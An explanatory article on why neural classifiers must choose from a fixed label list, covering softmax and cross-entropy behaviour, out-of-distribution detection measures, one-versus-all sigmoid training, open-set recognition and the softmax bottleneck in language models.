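# What restricts the answers a neural network can give: fixed labels, unsupervised learning and unfamiliar inputs

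## How a network turns an input into an answer

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several categories. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on examples. Someone chooses the categories before training starts. This list of labels stays the same afterwards, and every answer the classifier returns comes from it.

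Developers can train a network on photographs labelled "cat", "dog" or "truck" until it names new photographs of cats, dogs and trucks well. If a user then gives it a photograph of an aeroplane, it still returns "cat", "dog" or "truck", because those are its only possible answers. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) illustrates this forced choice with a picture of rocks, which a network trained on everyday objects and animals classifies as "baseball". Such an answer alone doesn't show whether the network learned its classes badly. The steps between the photograph and the word explain why.

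### From pixels to a name

The photograph reaches the network as numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high becomes 150,528 numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel. Developers first resize the picture and rescale its numbers to match the form the network received in training. According to *Models and pre-trained weights*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library PyTorch, there is no standard way to do this, and doing it wrongly can lower accuracy.

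The encoder, which makes up most of the network, turns these numbers into the features, a much shorter vector of perhaps 512 numbers. It has many layers, each of which combines the numbers from the layer before it. The network learns the features during training, and nobody assigns them meanings. A feature may increase when the input shows fur, wheels, or some mixture that has no name.

The last layer receives the features and returns the logits, which are raw scores, one for each class. Every class has its own 512 weights and one added constant. If h₁ to h₅₁₂ are the features, and w₁ to w₅₁₂ and b are the weights and the constant that belong to "truck", then

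logit(truck) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₁₂h₅₁₂ + b

A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The layer holds three sets of weights and therefore produces three scores. It has no fourth set from which a score for "aeroplane" could come. (Names for the layers vary. Bendale and Boult count the softmax as the final layer and so place the logits in the "penultimate layer", a name that many other writers keep for the features.)

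The softmax receives the three logits and returns three positive numbers that sum to one:

p(truck) = exp(logit(truck)) / [exp(logit(cat)) + exp(logit(dog)) + exp(logit(truck))]

Suppose the network gives the aeroplane logits of 0.5 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 2.0 for "truck". Their exponentials are about 1.65, 1.22 and 7.39, which add up to 10.26. Dividing each by this sum gives 0.16, 0.12 and 0.72. People usually read these results as probabilities. They are the shares of a total of 1 that the softmax assigns to the listed classes, and adding the same number to every logit would leave them unchanged.

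Finally, the argmax returns the position of the largest of the three shares, here the third. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) also writes a classifier's answer as the argmax of its softmax outputs. The softmax affects the confidence a user sees but not the label, because the exponential function preserves order and the argmax would pick the same class from the raw logits.

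The argmax returns only a position in a list, and the name comes from outside the network. PyTorch's example code for ResNet-50, a common image network, applies the softmax, takes the argmax, and looks up the category name at that position in a separate list stored with the weights. If a programmer replaced "cat, dog, truck" in such a list with "chat, chien, camion", the classifier would output French names without further training. The code prints one name and one percentage for every picture, without checking whether the picture belongs to any of the categories.

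A model's output space is the set of all answers it can return, whatever the input. The output space of the classifier in the example has three members.

### Where the training target comes from

To train a classifier, an algorithm compares the network's output with a target, measures the difference with a formula called the loss, and changes the weights to reduce that difference. The usual division of machine learning into supervised, unsupervised and self-supervised learning is based on where the target comes from.

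In supervised learning the target comes from outside the data, usually from people. Someone looks at a photograph, writes "dog", and the algorithm adjusts the network so that it gives "dog" a larger share for that photograph. The trained model's output is a label from the list. (Supervised learning also covers regression, where the target is a quantity such as the price of a house.)

In unsupervised learning, the examples have no labels, and the algorithm looks for structure in the collection. A clustering algorithm given ten thousand photographs might sort them into three groups of similar pictures. It gives each photograph a cluster number, but the groups have no names until a person looks at them and names them. A generative model trained on the same photographs outputs a new image.

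In self-supervised learning, a program computes the target from the data, so nobody has to label anything. For example, it hides the last word of "The dog chased the cat" and trains a network to predict it. The hidden word is the target, and the network outputs a token, one of the fixed pieces of text from which a language model builds its output. With images, the program may instead cut two patches from one photograph and train the encoder to give them similar features. People then use the feature vector as the output.

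Some researchers count self-supervised learning as a branch of unsupervised learning, since neither requires labels written by people. Distinguishing the two is still useful in practice because predicting a hidden word has a definite right answer for each example, while clustering does not.

### What a model can express, what training favours, and what is correct

Discussions of the aeroplane tend to mix three questions: which answers the model can give, which answers training makes likely, and which answer is correct.

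The output space is the set of answers a model can give. For an ordinary classifier, the label list fixes this set before training begins, and neither more photographs of dogs nor a better encoder would change it. The model's weights determine which of the available answers it gives for a particular input. If the features that separate trucks from animals include smooth metal surfaces and straight edges, an aeroplane will probably receive a high score for "truck". If all the trucks in the training set were on city streets and many of the dogs were on open grass, the model might label an aeroplane on an airfield "dog".

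Whether an answer is correct depends on what the picture shows and what the user wants to know, not on the network's list of answers or its weights. This picture shows an aeroplane, so all three available answers are wrong if the user wants the name of the object. But "truck" may well be right if the user wants to know which of the three the object most resembles.

When the classifier returns "cat" for a dog, the right label was available but training failed to make it the most likely one, so more or better examples might help. When it returns "truck" for an aeroplane, no setting of the weights could have produced the right answer, because "aeroplane" is not among its labels. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) defines accuracy, the usual measure of a classifier, as the share of test inputs for which the argmax matches the true class. On a test set made up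 entirely of aeroplanes, this classifier's accuracy is zero before and after training, whichever encoder it uses, so the score is no evidence of what the network has learned. The features of aeroplanes may lie far from those of trucks even when the classifier labels both "truck".

Developers can also expand the system's possible responses to include abstention, which means choosing none of the offered answers. They might add a fourth class named "none of these", or write a rule that withholds the label when the largest share is too small. Whether the system abstains on the right pictures depends on its training and on the rule.

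### Inputs from outside the training distribution

Classifiers of this type rely on the closed-set assumption that every input belongs to one of the listed classes. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, describe this assumption as normal in supervised classification and add that it makes learning simpler. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, say that most existing models are trained under a stricter assumption, that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, meaning the same source with the same mixture of subjects, cameras and conditions. If a classifier has a "dog" class but was trained only on daytime photographs, a photograph of a dog at night satisfies the closed-set assumption but violates the stricter one.

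An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is drawn from a different distribution than the training data. The night-time dog and the aeroplane are both OOD, for different reasons.

The aeroplane is a case of semantic shift, in which some inputs now belong to classes absent from the label list. Li and colleagues give the example of a driving system trained on data containing cars and pedestrians that then encounters a kangaroo. The night-time dog is a case of covariate shift, in which inputs look different but their correct labels stay the same. If X is the input and Y is its label, covariate shift changes P(X), the distribution of inputs, but not P(Y|X), the distribution of labels for a given input. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines it this way. Yang and colleagues write semantic shift as a change in P(Y), which also changes P(X). Their notation is slightly too broad here,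 because P(Y) also changes when users send more dog pictures and fewer cat pictures, whereas the change that matters for a classifier's answers is the arrival of a class missing from the list.

The two shifts can occur separately or together. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes, so an aeroplane photographed at night has shifted along both. The classifier's list has no correct label for the aeroplane, so it is better to abstain. The night-time dog does have a correct label on the list, and a good classifier should find it. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that research had largely left out inputs like the dog, which look unfamiliar but belong to a listed class, and that a system should classify them while flagging new classes.

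Yang and colleagues mention exceptions, such as medical imaging and other high-risk uses, where developers may want a model to decline any input that departs from its training data, including an image of a familiar condition recorded on an unfamiliar scanner. Much of the literature still uses "OOD" for semantic shift alone, so it helps to check which shift a paper is about.

### Two measures of detection

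A detector is meant to separate familiar inputs from OOD inputs. It computes a score for each input, such as the largest softmax share, and accepts the input as familiar if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the detector accept fewer OOD inputs, such as aeroplanes, but reject more familiar ones, such as dogs. Two standard measures of a detector's performance take this trade-off into account.

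AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. If three familiar photographs, the positive cases, score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two aeroplanes score 0.7 and 0.3, there are six pairs to compare. The familiar photograph scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The curve plots the share of positive cases the detector accepts against the share of negative cases it accepts, as the threshold varies across all its values.

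Papers differ in which group they treat as positive. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* treats the OOD inputs as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that the choice does not affect AUROC, provided that one also reverses the sign of the score. Every pair that was in the right order then stays in the right order.

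FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted as familiar at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. If that threshold accepts 95 of 100 familiar photographs and 40 of 100 unfamiliar photographs of aeroplanes, FPR@95 is 40%. Lower values are better. Liang and colleagues defined the measure this way in 2017, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the same definition.

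The choice of positive group does affect FPR95. Some researchers raise the threshold until the detector catches 95 of the 100 aeroplanes, then count the familiar photographs it wrongly flags, which might be 30. The same detector then has an FPR95 of 40% in one paper and 30% in another. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found papers that cite one another and switch between the two conventions without explanation.

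Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are. This makes results easier to compare across test sets, but it can mislead anyone who plans to use the detector. Suppose the classifier receives 10,000 photographs, ten of them of aeroplanes, and the detector has an FPR@95 of 40% and runs at that threshold. It will accept about four of the aeroplane photographs and reject six, but it will also reject about 500 photographs of cats, dogs and trucks.

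## The label list, the softmax and the training loss

Before training, developers make three decisions that together force a classifier to choose from a fixed list of labels. They write the list, which sets the number of outputs. They put a softmax after the last layer, which makes the outputs sum to one. They also choose the cross-entropy loss, which is low only when the network gives a large share of that total to the label an annotator assigned.

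With K labels, the last layer returns K logits for every input. In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) give the example of a digit classifier that receives a letter and assigns it one of the ten digits. They use the term closed-set classification only when every input after deployment belongs to one of the known classes. The digit classifier therefore performs closed-set classification on American postcodes, which contain only digits, but not on British ones, which also contain letters.

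### How the softmax divides a fixed total

Suppose the network returns logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0.1 for "truck". Their exponentials are about 7.389, 2.718 and 1.105, which add up to 11.212, so the softmax gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10.

Subtracting 10 from each logit doesn't change the probabilities. The new logits are −8, −9 and −9.9, and their exponentials are about 0.00034, 0.00012 and 0.00005. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 again. Since exp(z − 10) equals exp(z) × exp(−10), the factor exp(−10) appears in every numerator and in the denominator, and it cancels.

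The softmax therefore discards the overall level of the logits. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) proves that it discards nothing else: two sets of logits with the same softmax outputs can differ only by one constant added to all of them. The gaps between logits can be recovered from the outputs, because the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the example, the gap between "cat" and "dog" is log(0.659/0.242), which is 1. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes the discarded information as a missing degree of freedom. M outputs can vary in only M − 1 independent ways, because they must sum to one.

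The size of the gaps between logits does affect the shares. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0.2 raises the share for "cat" from 0.66 to 0.86. De Brébisson and Vincent (2016) point out in *The Z-loss* that adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, but multiplying them all by the same number can change it. A large share therefore means that one logit is well above the others, even if all of them are very low.

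Katanyukul and Nakjai (2021), in *Recognition Awareness*, suggest a more careful reading of each output, as the conditional probability of the class given the input and given that the input belongs to some listed class. The 0.66 then means that if the picture shows a cat, a dog or a truck, there is a 66% chance that it shows a cat. For an aeroplane the condition is false, and the number has no bearing on what the picture shows. This reading is sound, but it requires the user to judge whether the condition holds, and a user who sees "cat, 66%" cannot tell that from the outputs.

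### What the cross-entropy loss rewards

For each training image, the target y is a list of K numbers, with a 1 at the annotator's label and 0 everywhere else. Programmers call this one-hot encoding. The cross-entropy loss is

L = −Σ yₖ log pₖ = −log p_c

where pₖ is the softmax share of class k and c is the annotator's label. The zeros in the target remove every term except one. If we write out the softmax, the loss becomes

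L = −z_c + log Σ exp(zₖ)

where zₖ is the logit of class k. With the logits from the example, the loss is 0.42 if the label is "cat", 1.42 if it is "dog" and 2.32 if it is "truck".

Only the probability given to the assigned label affects the loss. If the label is "cat" and the network gives it 0.66, the loss is the same whether the other two labels get 0.24 and 0.10 or 0.17 each. An even split, the closest that three softmax outputs can come to abstaining, gives a loss of log 3, or about 1.10, on every image. A softmax output never quite reaches 1, so the loss never quite reaches zero. De Brébisson and Vincent warn that minimising it could therefore push the logits to extreme values.

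The formula also cannot represent "none of these". Suppose a programmer adds a picture of an aeroplane to the training set with the target (0, 0, 0). Every term in the sum is then zero, so the loss is zero whatever the network returns, and the network learns nothing from the picture.

### Why training gives no direct signal about the level

Training adjusts the weights by following the gradient, which records how much the loss would change if each number changed slightly. The gradient with respect to the logits takes two steps to derive. The term −z_c contributes −1 for the assigned label and 0 for every other class, which is −yₖ in both cases. The derivative of log Σ exp(zⱼ) with respect to zₖ is exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), which is the softmax share pₖ. Together they give

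∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ

For the example with the label "cat", the gradient is (0.66 − 1, 0.24, 0.10), or (−0.34, 0.24, 0.10). Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the "cat" logit and lowers the other two. The gradient's entries always add up to zero, because the shares sum to one and so do the entries of the target. The pressure to raise one logit therefore equals the combined pressure to lower the rest, and there is no pressure to move them all up or down together. Subtracting 10 from every logit also leaves the gradient unchanged.

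This has a consequence for the weights of the last layer. One step of plain gradient descent changes the weights of class k by an amount proportional to (pₖ − yₖ)h, where h is the vector of features. Added up over all classes, these changes cancel. The sum of the class weights therefore keeps the random value it had before training, and so does the sum of the added constants. The level of the logits can still drift, because training also changes the encoder and hence the features, but no part of the loss depends on where it ends up. (Weight decay, a common extra penalty that shrinks weights towards zero, does pull on these sums, though it takes no account of the images.)

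Li, Xiao and Shen (2025), in *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning*, trained small image networks on handwritten digits and started the last layer's constants at average values ranging from 0 to 10. When they trained with softmax and cross-entropy and without weight decay on the constants, the constants' final values depended almost entirely on their starting values.

The level of the logits can still differ between inputs. An aeroplane may well produce lower logits than a truck as a by-product of how the features respond to it, and some detectors use raw logits for that reason. But the loss does not make this difference reliable.

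### Independent yes-or-no outputs

Developers can replace the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The sigmoid converts each logit to a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so each output is a separate yes-or-no prediction and the outputs need not sum to 1. The table compares the two functions on the logits from the example, before and after subtracting 10.

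| Class | Logit | Softmax | Sigmoid | Logit − 10 | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 0.66 | 0.88 | −8 | 0.66 | 0.0003 |
| Dog | 1 | 0.24 | 0.73 | −9 | 0.24 | 0.0001 |
| Truck | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.52 | −9.9 | 0.10 | 0.00005 |

For the shifted logits, all three sigmoids are close to zero, and a programmer can write a rule that treats this as "none of these". Without that rule, a classifier using a plain argmax would return "cat" in both cases, because the sigmoid preserves the order of the logits, as the softmax does.

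The matching loss adds up one term per class. Researchers call it binary cross-entropy, and call the method one-versus-all training, because each output separates one class from all the others:

L = −log σ(z_c) − Σ log(1 − σ(zₖ)), with the sum running over every class k except c

The gradient of binary cross-entropy with respect to zₖ is σ(zₖ) − yₖ. It has the same form as the softmax gradient, but its entries don't have to sum to zero. With the label "cat" and the original logits, they are −0.12, 0.73 and 0.52, which add up to about 1.14, so training lowers the average logit. With the shifted logits they add up to almost −1, so training raises it. Li, Xiao and Shen say that cross-entropy measures the relative values of the scores, while binary cross-entropy measures their absolute values. The target (0, 0, 0) also becomes meaningful, because training on it lowers every output.

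With sigmoids, every output can be low on an unfamiliar picture, but ordinary training doesn't ensure this. Every training picture shows a cat, a dog or a truck, so no target is 0 for every label, and training adjusts the "truck" output only to separate trucks from cats and dogs. If detecting smooth metal is enough to separate them, an aeroplane can still receive a "truck" output near 1.

### What one-versus-all training has achieved

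In *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers*, Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020) attributed confident errors on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs to the closed-world assumption built into the softmax. To test the alternative, they trained otherwise identical image networks with softmax and one-vs-all losses. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and also tested on SVHN, a collection of house-number images.

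Two studies repeat the comparison under harder conditions. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, corrupted pictures with noise, blur and similar damage. They retrained only the last layer of softmax-trained networks for sigmoids. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained networks to recognise five conditions of apple leaves, such as rust and scab, and then tested them on cars, textures and flowers. None of the networks in the comparisons below were trained on OOD examples.

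| Study | Familiar images | OOD images | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padhy and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Padhy and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Padhy and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Padhy and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Li and Shelhamer | CIFAR-10, corrupted | SVHN, corrupted | 0.78 | 0.81 |
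| Li and Shelhamer | ImageNet, corrupted | ImageNet-O, corrupted | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Shah | Apple leaves | Cars | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Shah | Apple leaves | Textures | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Shah | Apple leaves | Flowers | 0.42 | 0.79 |

The sigmoids did at least as well as the softmax in every row. The gains range from zero to very large; they are largest with five or ten classes and close to zero with a hundred or a thousand. On corrupted ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, both versions did worse than chance at picking out objects from unlisted classes. The number of classes may not fully explain the pattern, because Li and Shelhamer kept the encoder unchanged after softmax training, so training with sigmoids could change the features less than in the other two studies.

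Shah's gains call for some caution because the softmax AUROC for flowers is 0.415 in the results table but 0.58 in the discussion of the same experiment. The higher figure would reduce the improvement from 0.38 to about 0.21. The gains also come from a single researcher working on one dataset. Still, if the 0.415 holds up, it is a striking failure, because an AUROC below 0.5 implies that the softmax network gives flowers more confidence than the leaves it was trained on.

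With this change, networks usually lose little accuracy on familiar classes. Padhy and colleagues found similar accuracy with both losses on ImageNet. Li, Xiao and Shen fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the same dataset and measured 76.7% with cross-entropy and 77.1% with binary cross-entropy. On a much stricter measure, based on whether a single threshold for all images separates the scores of correct classes from those of wrong ones, cross-entropy reached 34% and binary cross-entropy 67%. One would expect this gap if softmax training lets the level of the logits vary from image to image. De Brébisson and Vincent even found that sigmoids gave the lowest error on the top guess when a network predicted the next word from a vocabulary of 10,000.

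In Li and Shelhamer's test on corrupted ImageNet, however, switching from a softmax to sigmoids lowered accuracy from 18.2% to 15.1%. Sigmoids gave a better trade-off when combined with Tent, a method that keeps adjusting a network on the images it receives after deployment. On corrupted CIFAR-10 with house numbers mixed in, Tent had an AUROC of 0.70 with a softmax and 0.83 with sigmoids, at nearly equal accuracy.

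The softmax can still be a reasonable choice for detecting unfamiliar inputs. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) compared cross-entropy with three losses based on distances or rankings, and cross-entropy gave the most consistent detection overall. They didn't include one-versus-all training. Padhy and colleagues also tried a one-versus-all version that bases each logit on the distance between the features and a learned class centre. It gave more trustworthy confidence on corrupted images, but when a network trained on CIFAR-10 was tested on house numbers, its AUROC was only 0.62, below that of the ordinary softmax. Removing the requirement that outputs sum to one helps in some settings, but nobody has yet shown that it helps reliably when the label list is long.

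### Outputs that are quantities

A regression network returns a number instead of a label, and the function after its last layer determines which numbers are possible. Without such a function, the output can be any number. An exponential restricts it to positive numbers, which suits prices. A sigmoid multiplied by 100 keeps it between 0 and 100, which might seem to suit a person's age.

That last network has a limit much like a missing label. No setting of its weights can produce the right answer for a photograph of a woman aged 110. Removing the sigmoid would let the network output 110, but it would allow −5 too. The network also returns an age for a photograph of an aeroplane. Although a very low score might indicate an unfamiliar picture in a one-versus-all classifier, here it corresponds to a very young age. A score of −8 gives 100 × σ(−8), or about 0.03 years, the age of a newborn baby.

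Regression networks often train on the squared error, ½(o − y)², where o is the output and y the true value. Its gradient is o − y, so training does fix the level of the output. De Brébisson and Vincent describe classifiers that also use this loss, with unbounded outputs and targets of 0 and 1. The loss penalises the correct class for scoring above 1, which they say slows training.

### One label for each image

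One-hot targets follow the convention that each picture has exactly one correct label, but many photographs don't fit it. Suppose a picture shows a cat and a dog, and the annotator labels it "dog". The gradient of the loss with respect to the "cat" score is then the softmax probability of "cat". This is positive, so training lowers the "cat" score even though the picture contains a cat.

If the training set holds many such pictures, and annotators labelled half of them "cat" and the other half "dog", the average loss on them is −½ log p(cat) − ½ log p(dog), which is lowest when both probabilities are 0.5. The same output is also right for a blurred picture of one animal that could equally well be either, so the softmax gives identical numbers for two situations that need different answers.

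Scoring has the same defect. If a picture shows a dog and a cat and the annotator wrote "dog", the test counts "cat" as an error, although anyone looking at the picture would accept it. On pictures where the annotator chose between the two labels at random, even a classifier that recognises both animals perfectly would score only 50% on average.

With sigmoids, the outputs for both animals can be near 1 at once, but only if the annotations list both. If the network were trained on the same one-label data, its "cat" output would settle near 0.5 for these pictures, because annotators labeled half of them "cat". Developers therefore have to change the labels as well as the output function.

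Some people use sigmoids even when each original photograph has one label, because popular training methods called Mixup and CutMix blend two photographs into one, and the result can contain two listed objects. Li, Xiao and Shen report that Wightman and colleagues adopted binary cross-entropy in 2021 because it fits such mixtures. In their own tests, Li, Xiao and Shen also found an advantage without blending, so fitting the mixtures can't be the only reason it works.

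Other researchers remove the difficult pictures. Shah, for example, excluded leaves with several diseases from the apple-leaf collection, reasoning that overlapping classes make it much harder to define what counts as OOD. This is a reasonable way to isolate one problem, but an orchard will contain leaves with both rust and scab, and a five-way softmax has to divide its total probability between the two diseases.

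### Where the closed-set criticism comes from

Researchers have known that the forced choice is a problem for as long as they have used the softmax. Katanyukul and Nakjai credit Bridle with combining softmax and cross-entropy in 1990. Bisgin and colleagues trace one remedy, an extra "garbage" class, to 1990 work by Matan and colleagues.

Scheirer and colleagues formally defined the problem in 2013. They introduced open space risk, which Bendale and Boult summarise as the risk that comes with labelling data far from any known training example. An ordinary linear classifier draws a single boundary and gives the same label to everything on one side of it, however distant. Scheirer and colleagues proposed a classifier that draws two boundaries and applies the label only to the region between them. A sigmoid output with a threshold of 0.5 has one boundary, the set of features where the logit is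 zero, so one-versus-all training leaves much of this risk in place.

Bendale and Boult extended the criticism to deep networks, calling the softmax a significant part of the problem "because of its closed nature". A threshold can reject some unfamiliar pictures, because the softmax sometimes gives every class a low probability. For one of their photographs from an unlisted class, the highest probability is only 0.15. But they also examined "fooling" images, artificial patterns that other researchers had constructed to score highly on a chosen class. One of these gets a probability of 1.0, higher than the 0.94 for a real photograph of the same class. They suggest that such a pattern can succeed partly by lowering the scores of the other classes, which shrinks the denominator of the softmax.

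OpenMax, their proposed replacement for softmax, drops the rule that the listed classes' probabilities must add up to 1. They didn't add an "other" class and train it on more pictures because developers can collect examples only of the unlisted things they expect.

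## How the width of the last layer limits the answers

Every label on the list has its own logit, but the classifier may still be unable to return some labels for any input. The last layer computes all the logits from the same features, so when there are fewer features than classes, some combinations of logits are impossible. Papers on this limit call the number of features D and the number of classes V, for vocabulary.

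For example, a network with a single feature h, no added constants, and weights of 1 for "cat", 0 for "dog" and −1 for "truck" has logits of h, 0 and −h. "Cat" has the highest logit when h is positive, and "truck" does when h is negative. "Dog" can at best tie with the other two, when h is 0. A better encoder wouldn't help, because the encoder can only change h.

Adding the same constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax output, so V − 1 features are enough to remove the limit. A classifier with three labels needs only two features, so 512 is more than enough. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but the smaller ResNet-18 has only 512. The shortage is much greater in language models, which often have only a few thousand features for a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

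### The rank bound

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) states the limit in terms of matrices. The logits form a table with one row for each input and one column for each class. This table equals HWᵀ, where the matrix H holds the features of every input and W holds the weights of every class. Its rank is the smallest number of its columns whose weighted sums can produce all the others. Because each logit is a weighted sum of D features, the rank is at most D.

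A log-probability is a logit minus the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. Within a row this subtracts the same number from every entry, which can raise the rank by at most one:

rank(log P) ≤ D + 1

(The constants that many last layers add act like one more feature, fixed at 1, so they raise the bound by one.)

Let A be the same table filled with the true log-probabilities. If D < rank(A) − 1, the network's probabilities are wrong for at least one input, no matter which encoder it uses. Yang and colleagues named this the softmax bottleneck.

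### A listed class that can never win

Suppose a developer adds "aeroplane" to the label list of a very small network with two features, h₁ and h₂, and no added constants. After training, the last layer has these weights:

| Class | Weights | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | h₁ |
| Dog | (−1, 1) | −h₁ + h₂ |
| Truck | (−1, −1) | −h₁ − h₂ |
| Aeroplane | (0, 0) | 0 |

The "aeroplane" logit is always 0, and so is half the "cat" logit plus a quarter of the "dog" logit plus a quarter of the "truck" logit. A weighted average can't exceed the largest of its inputs, so the "aeroplane" logit is never larger than all three of the others. At best, all four are tied, which happens when both features are 0. Softmax gives "aeroplane" a probability of at most 1/(1 + 2√2), or about 26%, so the loss on a picture of an aeroplane is at least 1.34 even with a perfect encoder.

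If we plot the weights as points, the point for "aeroplane" lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) credits Demeter and colleagues with proving the general rule in 2020. Without added constants, a class can't win if its weights lie inside the convex hull of the others. In two dimensions, the convex hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

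Adding a constant to each logit can make "aeroplane" a possible answer. If the constant is 1 for "aeroplane" and 0 for the other classes, features of (0, 0) give logits of 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the network answers "aeroplane". It gives that answer everywhere inside the triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (1, 2) and (1, −2), but nowhere outside it. The farthest corners are about 2.24 from the origin, so if the encoder only produced feature vectors longer than that, the network could never answer "aeroplane". Grivas and colleagues point out that constants create such bounded regions, and that an encoder may not produce any feature vectors inside them.

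Changing the weights also works. With weights of (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), each class wins whenever the features point in its direction. Two features are enough to let any number of classes win if the classes' weights lie on a circle. The ranking of the other classes is more restricted. Grivas and colleagues show that two features without constants allow only 12 of the 24 possible rankings of four classes. The constant in the example raises the number to 18.

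An unreachable class is on the label list but outside the output space when the program answers with the argmax. The program could still return that class if it sampled its answer from the softmax probabilities instead.

### Unreachable tokens in published models

To find out whether this happens in practice, Grivas and colleagues searched 7 language models and 143 translation models. For each token, their program used the token's own weights as the features and checked which token won. If another token won, the program reflected the features across the boundary between the two and tried again, up to 2,500 times. It passed the remaining tokens to a slower method, linear programming, which either finds features that make the token win or proves that there are none with every value between −100 and 100.

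They found no unreachable tokens in the language models, which included BERT and GPT-2. Thirteen translation models had unreachable tokens, all among the 32 from the Helsinki group. The Helsinki models have 512 features and added constants, but so do many of the other 111 translation models, in which every token was reachable. The affected tokens were mostly rare and noisy. The paper gives two totals for them, 427 and 476, of which 307 were single characters. Only two were word stems, the English fragment "erecti" and most of a Russian word for "preliminary", and both entered the vocabulary through quirks in how the software splits text. A translation model could usually write the same word with other tokens.

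Random weights rarely make classes unreachable either. Grivas and colleagues estimate that a last layer with 10,000 classes and uniformly random weights should have no unreachable classes once D exceeds about 30. With many dimensions, one point is unlikely to fall inside the hull of the others.

But the search covers only the last layer, so it counts a token as reachable if any set of features gives that token the highest score, even if no sentence would make the encoder produce those features.

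### How much the bottleneck distorts probabilities

The rank bound applies to the whole set of probabilities, so it can make some of them wrong even when the right token always gets the highest probability. Yang and colleagues hypothesised that natural language has a high rank, because the likely next word depends on context in so many ways. For example, "Korea" often follows "north" in international news but rarely in a textbook on American domestic history. They doubted that a few hundred basic patterns could generate all such differences, but they had no way to measure the true probabilities.

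The evidence came from a different output layer, a mixture of softmaxes, which computes several softmax distributions from the same table of weights and averages them. The averaging comes after the exponentials, so the rank bound no longer applies. On a standard collection of newspaper text, this lowered perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and a value of 50 corresponds to an even choice among 50 tokens. The improvement fits the hypothesis that the rank was the obstacle, but it isn't proof, because a mixture also changes how the network learns.

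In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) showed that the bound is weaker than it appears. With at least two features, a last layer can give the most likely token any probability it should have, for every context, however large the vocabulary. Their proof uses the circle of weights, with the features pointing at the desired token and their length α varying. When α is close to 0, every token has a probability of about 1/V. As α grows, the chosen token's probability approaches 1, and because the softmax is continuous, it passes through every value in between. With the four weights on the circle and α = 2, "cat" gets 0.78, "dog" and "aeroplane" get 0.10 each, and "truck", opposite "cat", gets 0.01. Changing α could give "cat" any other probability above a quarter, but "truck" could never be the second most likely token after "cat".

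The bottleneck therefore restricts the probabilities of tokens further down the ranking. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove that even a last layer with random weights can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely tokens. Their experiments with random and trained weights support this, and they question whether the bottleneck limits large language models much. But they also derive an upper limit on how many probabilities a trained last layer can specify.

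Izzo (2026) tested the hypothesis about rank on real text in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*. For a given string, he counted how often each token followed it in the training corpus of the Pythia language models. A network that could represent anything would minimise its training loss by predicting these frequencies. He then discarded the encoder and fitted two free matrices to the frequencies for about 84,000 strings, keeping only the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model's limit of 2,560 features. The matrices matched the frequencies far better than any of the trained models did, including one with 12 billion parameters. The width of the last layer therefore explains little of the models' error on these strings.

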